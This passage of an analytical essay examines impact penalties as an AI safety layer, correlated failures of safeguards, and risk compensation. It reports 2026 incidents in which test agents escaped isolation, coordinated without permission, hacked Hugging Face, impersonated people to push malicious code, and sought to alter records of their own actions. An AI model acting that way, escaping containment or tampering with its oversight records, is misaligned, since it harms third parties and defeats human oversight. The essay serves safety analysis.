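The reward and impact estimates can also fail together without tampering if both come from the same training data. Suppose the grid's records cover ten years without a major blackout. A model trained on them may predict that loosening the safety thresholds will reduce outages and have no serious consequences, which would overestimate the plan's reward and underestimate its impact.

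Many copies of a system can also share a flaw. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns of a similar problem with small reactors that share a site and equipment such as a control room. An earthquake could damage several at once, although the safety case may have assumed only one would fail. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent with the same penalty, a situation that defeats the penalty in one copy will probably defeat it in every copy that encounters that situation.

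An optimizer that searches for the highest combined score will tend to find plans where the objective and the penalty are both wrong, even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the objective overrates 1% of harmful plans and the penalty independently misses 1%. A randomly chosen harmful plan then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. The table shows what happens as the agent examines more harmful plans, assuming it attempts one whenever both measures fail.

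| Harmful plans examined | Chance of harm with the objective and one penalty | With a second penalty in the score | With a separate check outside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

The second penalty and the separate check each miss 1% of harmful plans, independently of what the other layers miss. Once the agent can examine millions of plans, the second penalty is useless because the agent's search finds the harmful plans that the penalty misses. The check still works because it doesn't affect the score, so the search doesn't favor plans that pass it.

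This advantage disappears if the agent can submit another plan after each rejection. In the last row, about 1,000 harmful plans get past the objective and the penalty, and about ten of these would also pass the check, so an agent that keeps trying will find one. Developers therefore have to treat a rejection as a sign that the objective is wrong, and stop the agent until they have found out why.

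Training can weaken a check in the same way. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers use many largely independent methods to detect a badly aligned model, and retrain it whenever one finds a problem, until none does. It acknowledges that each round selects slightly for models that the methods can't detect. Suppose a check passes every good model and 1% of bad ones. If half of all training runs produce a bad model, the first model to pass has about a 1% chance of being bad. If 99% of runs produce a bad model, the chance is about 50%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence the more often training goes wrong, and developers may not know how often that is.

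Anthropic expects about half a dozen good methods to be enough for systems roughly as capable as a human expert. It doesn't expect this to hold for much more capable systems, which might get around the methods in ways no human tester would think of.

### Errors about values

If designers misunderstand what people value, the mistake can enter both the objective and the penalty. Leaving values out of the penalty can prevent this, which Alexander Turner gave as a reason for wanting a value-agnostic measure. He argued that impact measures are useful to the extent that people expect to fail at teaching a system their values. A measure that depends on the same teaching would fail along with it. Turner no longer endorses the list of requirements in which he made this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

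Critics such as Rohin Shah doubt that a penalty can be both safe and useful without information about values. If they are right, designers have to choose between an accurate penalty that shares the objective's mistakes and a less accurate one that makes different mistakes.

Whether a value-informed or a value-agnostic penalty is better depends on why objectives go wrong. Suppose again that the objective is wrong in 20% of cases. Some of these errors are misunderstandings about values, and the others are slips, such as a bug in the reward code. A value-informed penalty misses 80% of the harm from misunderstandings, because it shares them, but only 5% of the harm from slips. A value-agnostic penalty misses 40% of the harm from each. The table shows how often harm occurs. The last column assumes that the two penalties fail independently within each kind of error.

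| Share of wrong objectives due to misunderstandings | Value-informed penalty | Value-agnostic penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.75% | 8% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 12.25% | 8% | 4.9% |

With these numbers, the value-agnostic penalty is better if misunderstandings cause more than about 47% of wrong objectives. Developers can easily test for slips but don't know what they have misunderstood, so the value-informed penalty would probably look better in ordinary tests. They may therefore choose it even when it protects them less.

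The table does not account for useful work. If a value-agnostic penalty blocks so much of it that the developers turn the penalty weight down, the penalty will miss more than 40% of the harm. As a compromise for AUP, Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about and letting these protect the rest. The penalty would then register fewer irrelevant details but repeat some of the designers' mistakes about what matters.

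The independence of a value-informed penalty also depends on where its information comes from. If the objective comes from people's ratings of the system's answers, a second set of ratings will probably contain the same errors, because raters tend to be impressed by the same things. The method Krakovna cited, which infers preferences from the state in which people have left the world, would make different errors, perhaps mistaking neglect for a preference.

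The choice also depends on the kind of harm. One participant in the 2019 discussion of impact measures observed that AUP seems to aim at preventing catastrophes rather than every bad side effect. If so, a system that relied on AUP alone for safety would be unsuitable for ordinary tasks, such as inventing a better product, where smaller harms matter too. This is less of a problem when the penalty is one of several layers. A value-agnostic penalty could guard against very large changes, where an unforeseen error would do the most damage, while value-informed rules and tests dealt with everyday side effects. This division seems the most promising, but it still requires a measure that scores catastrophes much higher than useful work.

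### Making the layers fail differently

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a failure's root cause from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the parts to that cause. Designers can reduce either one. A better objective removes a root cause, which helps whether or not the failures are correlated. Engineers weaken the coupling by physically separating duplicate parts and making them different from each other.

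The most useful separation for an impact penalty is probably to have different software predict the reward and the impact. If both predictions come from language models, the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest using models from different developers rather than one model with two prompts, though even that helps only partly. A plain count of money spent, records deleted or permissions changed has less in common with a language model than a second language model does.

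A separate team could also design the penalty without seeing the reward function. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that this alone may not help much, because their students worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Giving the second team different information would help more. For example, if the first team has only a factory's production data, the second could have reports from people who live nearby.

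Developers should then test the layers together. The experiment suggested earlier, with a deliberately wrong objective, would also show how often the penalty fails when the objective has already failed. Anthropic proposes a demanding version of such a test for its detection methods, in which researchers who know all the methods try to build a bad model that gets past every one. Success would reveal a weakness the methods share, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many bad models the researchers didn't try.

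Testing can't practically show that layers fail independently when failures are supposed to be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two layers fail together less than once in a million cases, developers would need about three million realistic tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such levels of reliability. Multiplying the layers' small failure probabilities to get a tiny joint probability therefore relies on assuming independence, even if developers have measured each probability well.

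Some parts of a system can't have an independent backup. The IAEA cites a reactor's pressure vessel, whose sudden failure no other level of protection could reliably contain. Engineers compensate with better materials, regular inspections and additional safety margins. An AI system's optimizer similarly lacks an independent backup when it searches over the objective and the penalty together. Designers can compensate by capping the reward and restricting what the agent can access.

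Independent layers also block more useful work. If two checks each wrongly reject 10% of good plans, the system loses 10% of its good plans when the checks make the same mistakes and 19% when their mistakes are independent. Five such independent checks would reject about 41%. Designers can reduce this loss by having a person review rejected plans, as long as the reviewer has information that the checks didn't use.

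## The objection that a partial safeguard gives false assurance

The case for an impact penalty as one layer among several assumes that people behave the same way once they have it. They may not. The objection has three premises:

1. A determined optimizer, meaning a system that searches so widely that it is likely to find any gap in a safeguard, will get past the penalty.
2. The penalty reassures people, so they deploy the system more or watch it less.
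3. The extra exposure does more harm than the penalty prevents.

The last two are enough by themselves. A penalty that works half the time makes things worse if people respond by using the system three times as much. The better a system is at finding gaps in the penalty, the less extra use it takes to cancel the benefit.

### Searching for rare gaps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, bases his argument for the first premise on computer security. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert describes a program with about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs, of which $10^{100}$ make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't turn up one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and looks for one may find it. Any process that selects for unusual results can lead a program into states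 its designers never imagined, even without malice.

Adding weak protections doesn't help much against such a search. In the dialogue, a philanthropist suggests encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places is hardly safer than hiding two, because the failures are correlated. An attacker who can read two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The expert would store only a scrambled version of each password that nobody can turn back into the original, so the passwords stay safe even if someone reads the file.

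Yudkowsky wants a main defence that should hold by itself, rather than "a series of weaker fences". He concludes that AI developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something, and then rely on shallow defences to keep it from finding anything. An impact penalty on a system with a wrong objective is a shallow defence of this kind. But he also recommends further lines of defence behind the main one, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or add weak points. His argument therefore counts against relying on a penalty but is compatible with adding one as a further defence. However, nobody yet has a reliable way to specify the right objective, so the penalty may end up serving as the main defence.

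A sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), adds that small improvements achieve little in a project with poor foundations. If the odds against success are a million to one, improving them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. On this view, a penalty helps little in a system that is almost certain to fail.

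### The agent incidents of 2026

One reply to Yudkowsky is that many failures come from carelessness rather than clever search, so a penalty that stopped only the careless ones could still be useful. Official accounts of two incidents in July 2026 give some support to both sides.

In the first incident, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.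 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk.

OpenAI had also made ordinary mistakes. In late May, its staff had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests either. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test and found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers could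 reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the second incident during its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. But agents overstepped in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

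In both incidents, people left a gap and a persistent agent found it. The agent's search made people's carelessness more dangerous, so the two explanations mostly support each other. The incidents don't show that a determined optimizer gets past every safeguard, because an alert maintainer stopped one attack and ordinary protections would probably have prevented much of the other.

Even a large reduction in the rate of attacks may not be enough when there are many agents. If one agent in 100 would attack without a safeguard and one in 10,000 would attack with it, about three agents out of 30,000 would still attack. In July, the discoveries of a few agents helped hundreds of others.

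METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal what it was doing. METR leaves out accidents, so the list can't show whether carelessness or deliberate search causes more harm.

Neither OpenAI's account nor AISI's mentions an impact penalty, so we can only guess how well one would have worked. An agent with an impossible task can't earn its reward honestly, so the penalty for cheating has to outweigh the whole reward. If the reward is 1 point and breaking into a company has a measured impact of 5, any penalty weight λ above 0.2 is enough. But this works only if the measure registers the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions. If developers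 calculated the penalty from those records, an agent could lower it by changing them.

### Whether safeguards make people less careful

Safety engineers use the term risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Economists use the term moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else will bear the consequences.

The best-known evidence concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that the resulting deaths, including those of more pedestrians, offset the lives the equipment saved. Later research has often found that drivers compensate much less. In 2003, for instance, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws across American states and found that wider belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that drivers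 compensated.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of "risk homeostasis", in which people keep to a target level of risk and offset any added safety by behaving more dangerously. It also cites a 2004 study by Hagel and Meeuwisse that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. The seat-belt results suggest that Wilde's theory is too strong as a general rule, since a safeguard can change behaviour and still keep some of its benefit.

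A safeguard can also lead people to take more risk. The geographer Gilbert White and others have argued since the 1940s that flood protection encourages people to build on the land behind it. Suppose a flood destroys ten houses once every ten years, an average of one house a year. A levee is then built that stops every flood except one that comes once a century. With the same ten houses, the average loss falls to 0.1 houses a year. If people then build until there are 150 houses, it rises to 1.5, although most residents will never see a flood.

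An impact penalty that prevents the small, frequent side effects people notice could make a company confident enough to give the AI system more important work, where a rare failure would do more damage.

There is less evidence about AI developers. AISI's agents had no explicit instruction to avoid deceiving people or misusing internet access. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions, so one safeguard had made another seem less important. At OpenAI, the security team closed a known weakness on 5 July and then rebuilt the affected service. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. The leaders of that response did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating, so missing information may explain the decision to resume testing as well as overconfidence does.

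Developers also have reasons to compensate that drivers don't. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers agents whose mistakes a system can easily undo. Developers gain speed by letting such agents take shortcuts, while someone else pays for the repairs and bears the wider risk. A driver who relies too heavily on a seat belt bears at least some of the risk himself. This argument is about incentives, though, and doesn't show how much developers actually compensate.

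*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI companies and estimates how large the effect might be. In the model, when safety work becomes 25% more effective, racing companies raise the share of their effort spent on research from 50% to 61%. This uses up part of the gain, but the overall risk still falls, to 66%. If safety work instead becomes 25% less effective than at first, they spend 95% of their effort on research and the risk is 89%.

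Better safety work therefore reduces risk in the model even after companies respond to it. A shared rule on speed reduces risk far more, because it keeps research so low that the risk is 5.8%, or 4.9% if safety work is 25% more effective. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that the second premise can be true while the third is false.

### The break-even point

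If a penalty halves the harm from each deployment, it stops reducing total harm once the number of deployments doubles. The calculation changes when the penalty can't affect some kinds of harm at all. Let u be the share of expected harm that is out of its reach, and r the share of the remaining harm that it prevents. Total harm is the same as without the penalty when deployment has grown by a factor of

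$$m = \frac{1}{1-r(1-u)}$$

| Share of harm out of reach | Penalty prevents 50% of the rest | Penalty prevents 90% of the rest | Penalty prevents all of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | no limit |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a penalty can't prevent half of the expected harm, then even if it prevents all of the other half, more than doubling deployment would make the total expected harm higher than it was without the penalty. In the earlier example of agents doing each other favours, rare disasters accounted for about 97% of the expected harm and the penalty halved only the rest, so an increase in deployment of less than 2% would cancel its benefit.

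People can also cancel out the protection by monitoring the system less. Suppose a penalty halves the number of harmful actions, and monitoring catches 80% of them in time. If the company lets that rate fall to 60% because the system has a penalty, the share of harmful actions that monitoring misses doubles, and the penalty's benefit is gone. If the company also deploys the system 50% more, the two effects multiply, and the rate only has to fall to about 73% for the benefit to disappear.

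This break-even point leaves out the useful work that people deploy AI systems to do. Suppose each deployment does 3 units of good and 2 of harm, and a penalty reduces the harm to 1 without affecting the good. If the company goes from 100 deployments to 300, total harm rises from 200 units to 300, but the net benefit rises from 100 to 600. Many people would accept the extra harm if it is repairable and falls on those who benefit. They would have less reason to accept it if it falls on others or includes a disaster that no amount of useful work could make up for.

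False assurance is different from a deliberate decision to take more risk. Suppose a company behaves as Wilde's theory predicts and accepts a total expected harm of 10 units. Without a penalty, each deployment does 0.1 units of expected harm, so the company makes 100 deployments. A penalty halves the expected harm from each one. If the company knows this, it makes 200 deployments, and the total expected harm stays at 10. If it wrongly believes that the penalty prevents 90% of the harm, it makes 1,000 deployments, and the total expected harm is 50.

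The company expected a tenth of the original harm to remain, but half remains, so the total harm is five times what it intended. Ordinary tests make this mistake more likely because they mostly record frequent harms. If a penalty halves the harms that appear in tests but doesn't affect an equal amount that the tests miss, it reduces total harm by only 25%. A company that doubles its deployment because the tests showed harm falling by half will cause 50% more harm than before.

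### A higher climb and a worse fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that even effective safety measures may be dangerous. The three philosophers ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

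- A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

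Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm a failure would do grows by half each year. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the expected harm from the first failure is 2 units. If a safety measure reduces the chance to 40%, the first failure tends to come later, and its expected harm rises to 4 units. This result depends heavily on harm continuing to grow. If it stayed at 1 unit, the delay would not increase the expected harm.

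Of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider, one is the optimist's hope that safety measures might make failures rare. But rarer failures come later, and later failures are worse, so this reply needs safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that it will. First, every protection depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage requires no precision. Third, if developers use AI itself to improve safety, the danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

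These are good reasons to expect safety measures to remain imperfect. They are weaker evidence that a failure on the scale of 10,000 deaths is certain, because people might also stop making AI more powerful. If they stopped while any failure would still be small, they wouldn't need to reject safety measures. One reader of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong objected that it overlooks pausing, which the reader considered the central safety proposal.

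The second kind of reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, looks beyond the first failure. It comes in three versions:

- People may learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the argument against chalk applies again to each later climb, and that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.
- The benefits of advanced AI may outweigh even a catastrophe. They consider this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.
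- If a catastrophe is coming anyway, people can at least prevent smaller disasters before it. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 people. They agree about the example but doubt that anyone can be so certain about AI. Destroying the village might lead the town to take precautions, and apparent safety might attract funding that brings the catastrophe forward.

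This last version of holism seems the best reply. If AI development continues after every failure, people should count the harm from all the failures, not only the first. In the numerical example, reducing the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 40% then lowers the total expected harm over any fixed period by a fifth. The argument against safety works only if an early, smaller failure would make people stop or become much more careful.

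Events in July give some support to that possibility. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and required monitoring for more of its work. A safeguard that had prevented the break-in without anyone noticing might also have prevented these precautions. This is a disadvantage of a penalty that prevents minor failures unnoticed, although the break-in was far below the threshold that Cappelen and colleagues suggest for a failure.

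### Whether an impact penalty counts as mitigation

The third reply to the climbing argument is to reduce the damage from failures, as a safety net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, but they expect it to face the same limits as prevention. They compare undoing damage to cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which is much harder than throwing the stone. Mitigation may also delay failures until AI is more powerful.

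They add that it could make the timing of failures less predictable, which is harmful even if the average time stays the same. With harm growing by half each year, as before, a failure sure to come in year 5 does about 5 units of harm. A failure equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does about 9 units on average, because the late failure is much worse.

An impact penalty prevents some failures by making the agent choose a different plan, and mitigates others by making the agent carry out a bad objective on a smaller scale. The comparison with ripples doesn't fit well, since the penalty limits the size of the stone rather than undoing the splash. Cappelen and colleagues discuss measures that both prevent and mitigate. In their climbing example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so they might make the climb safer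 overall.

If the penalty in the numerical example reduces the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 40%, the delay alone raises the expected harm of the first failure from 2 to 4. If the penalty also halves the damage from a failure, expected harm returns to 2, and if it reduces the damage by three quarters, expected harm falls to 1. A penalty that limits damage enough can therefore be worthwhile even by the standard of Cappelen and colleagues, which considers only the first failure.

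Whether an impact penalty gives false assurance depends on what has failed. The penalty limits the damage from an error in the reward if it still registers the resulting changes, but it provides no mitigation if the agent has found a kind of harm that it doesn't register. A strong optimizer will tend to cause the second kind of failure.

The risk of false assurance also depends on how people manage the penalty. Turner's procedure and Overman and Bayati's method both relax it gradually, so good behaviour at one level of impact justifies allowing a higher level, and the safeguard can lead people to take more risk. This is less likely when the penalty keeps a fixed minimum strength and the system's permissions stay fixed.

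### Preventing false assurance

The objection depends on how people respond to a penalty, so some remedies concern people and procedures. One is to write down what the penalty doesn't cover. Companies in other industries use a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the people who write and review a safety case look for every "defeater", meaning anything that could show a claim in the argument to be false. They then gather evidence about each defeater, and if they can't refute it, they have to change the argument or the system.

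A company might claim that an impact penalty deters an agent from making large harmful changes. That claim could fail if the measure ignores some harms, if effects are slow, if the agent can alter records, or if rewards are large enough to outweigh the penalty. Listing these problems can't account for harms that nobody has thought of, but it would keep the company from treating "the system has an impact penalty" as a complete answer.

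*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The safety case records what could undo each claim, and it supports only a decision to fund more work. Its conclusion is that someone could argue the agent is safe to deploy once the company has added the specified controls and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. A company could likewise treat a penalty as a reason to continue testing a system, but not as permission to release it.

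Developers can also keep the warnings that a penalty would otherwise hide, which partly answers the objection. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses even when nobody was hurt. Whenever a penalty changes an agent's choice, the system could record the plan the agent would have chosen without it. If that plan was harmful, the objective is probably wrong. As with the eroded O-rings, the absence of an accident isn't evidence of a safety margin, so people should investigate as they would after an accident.

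Anyone who adds an impact penalty should report what else changes with it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research can bring dangers forward by making AI more capable, and recommends reporting safety improvements together with any side effects. For a penalty, the report should also cover changes in the number of deployments, the agent's permissions and the amount of monitoring. Readers could then judge whether exposure has grown enough to cancel the penalty's benefit.

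Fixed rules can keep monitoring from becoming lax. After its incident, OpenAI told staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI now requires anyone who wants to give agents internet access in a test to justify it. Neither rule makes an exception for systems that seem well behaved, so a company could apply both unchanged to a system with an impact penalty.

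Companies could go further and decide how widely to use a system, what permissions to give it and how closely to watch it as if it had no penalty. Exposure would then stay the same, and the penalty could increase harm only by leading the agent to a worse plan, as it did in the chemical plant. AISI similarly concluded after its incident that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. The reasoning resembles that of a principal who decides how much discretion to give an agent by assuming the largest bias it might have.

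To follow this rule, developers need to know how the system behaves without the penalty, and finding out can be dangerous. Both incidents in July happened while organizations were testing what their models could do without some of the usual safeguards. Tests without the penalty therefore need stronger isolation and closer monitoring than ordinary use.

Giving no credit also weakens a company's reason to install a penalty. If the penalty reduces the system's useful work by 5% and doesn't allow any additional use, the company only loses by installing it. A regulator could require the penalty anyway, or allow limited credit based on cautious estimates. Suppose a penalty prevents at least 70% of the harm within its reach in tests with deliberately wrong objectives, and independent reviewers judge that at most a quarter of all expected harm is beyond its reach. The break-even factor is then about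 2.1, and a regulator that wanted to keep some of the safety benefit might let deployment grow by half. The estimate of harm beyond the penalty's reach is the hardest to defend, and if reviewers can't put an upper limit on that harm, the company should get no credit.
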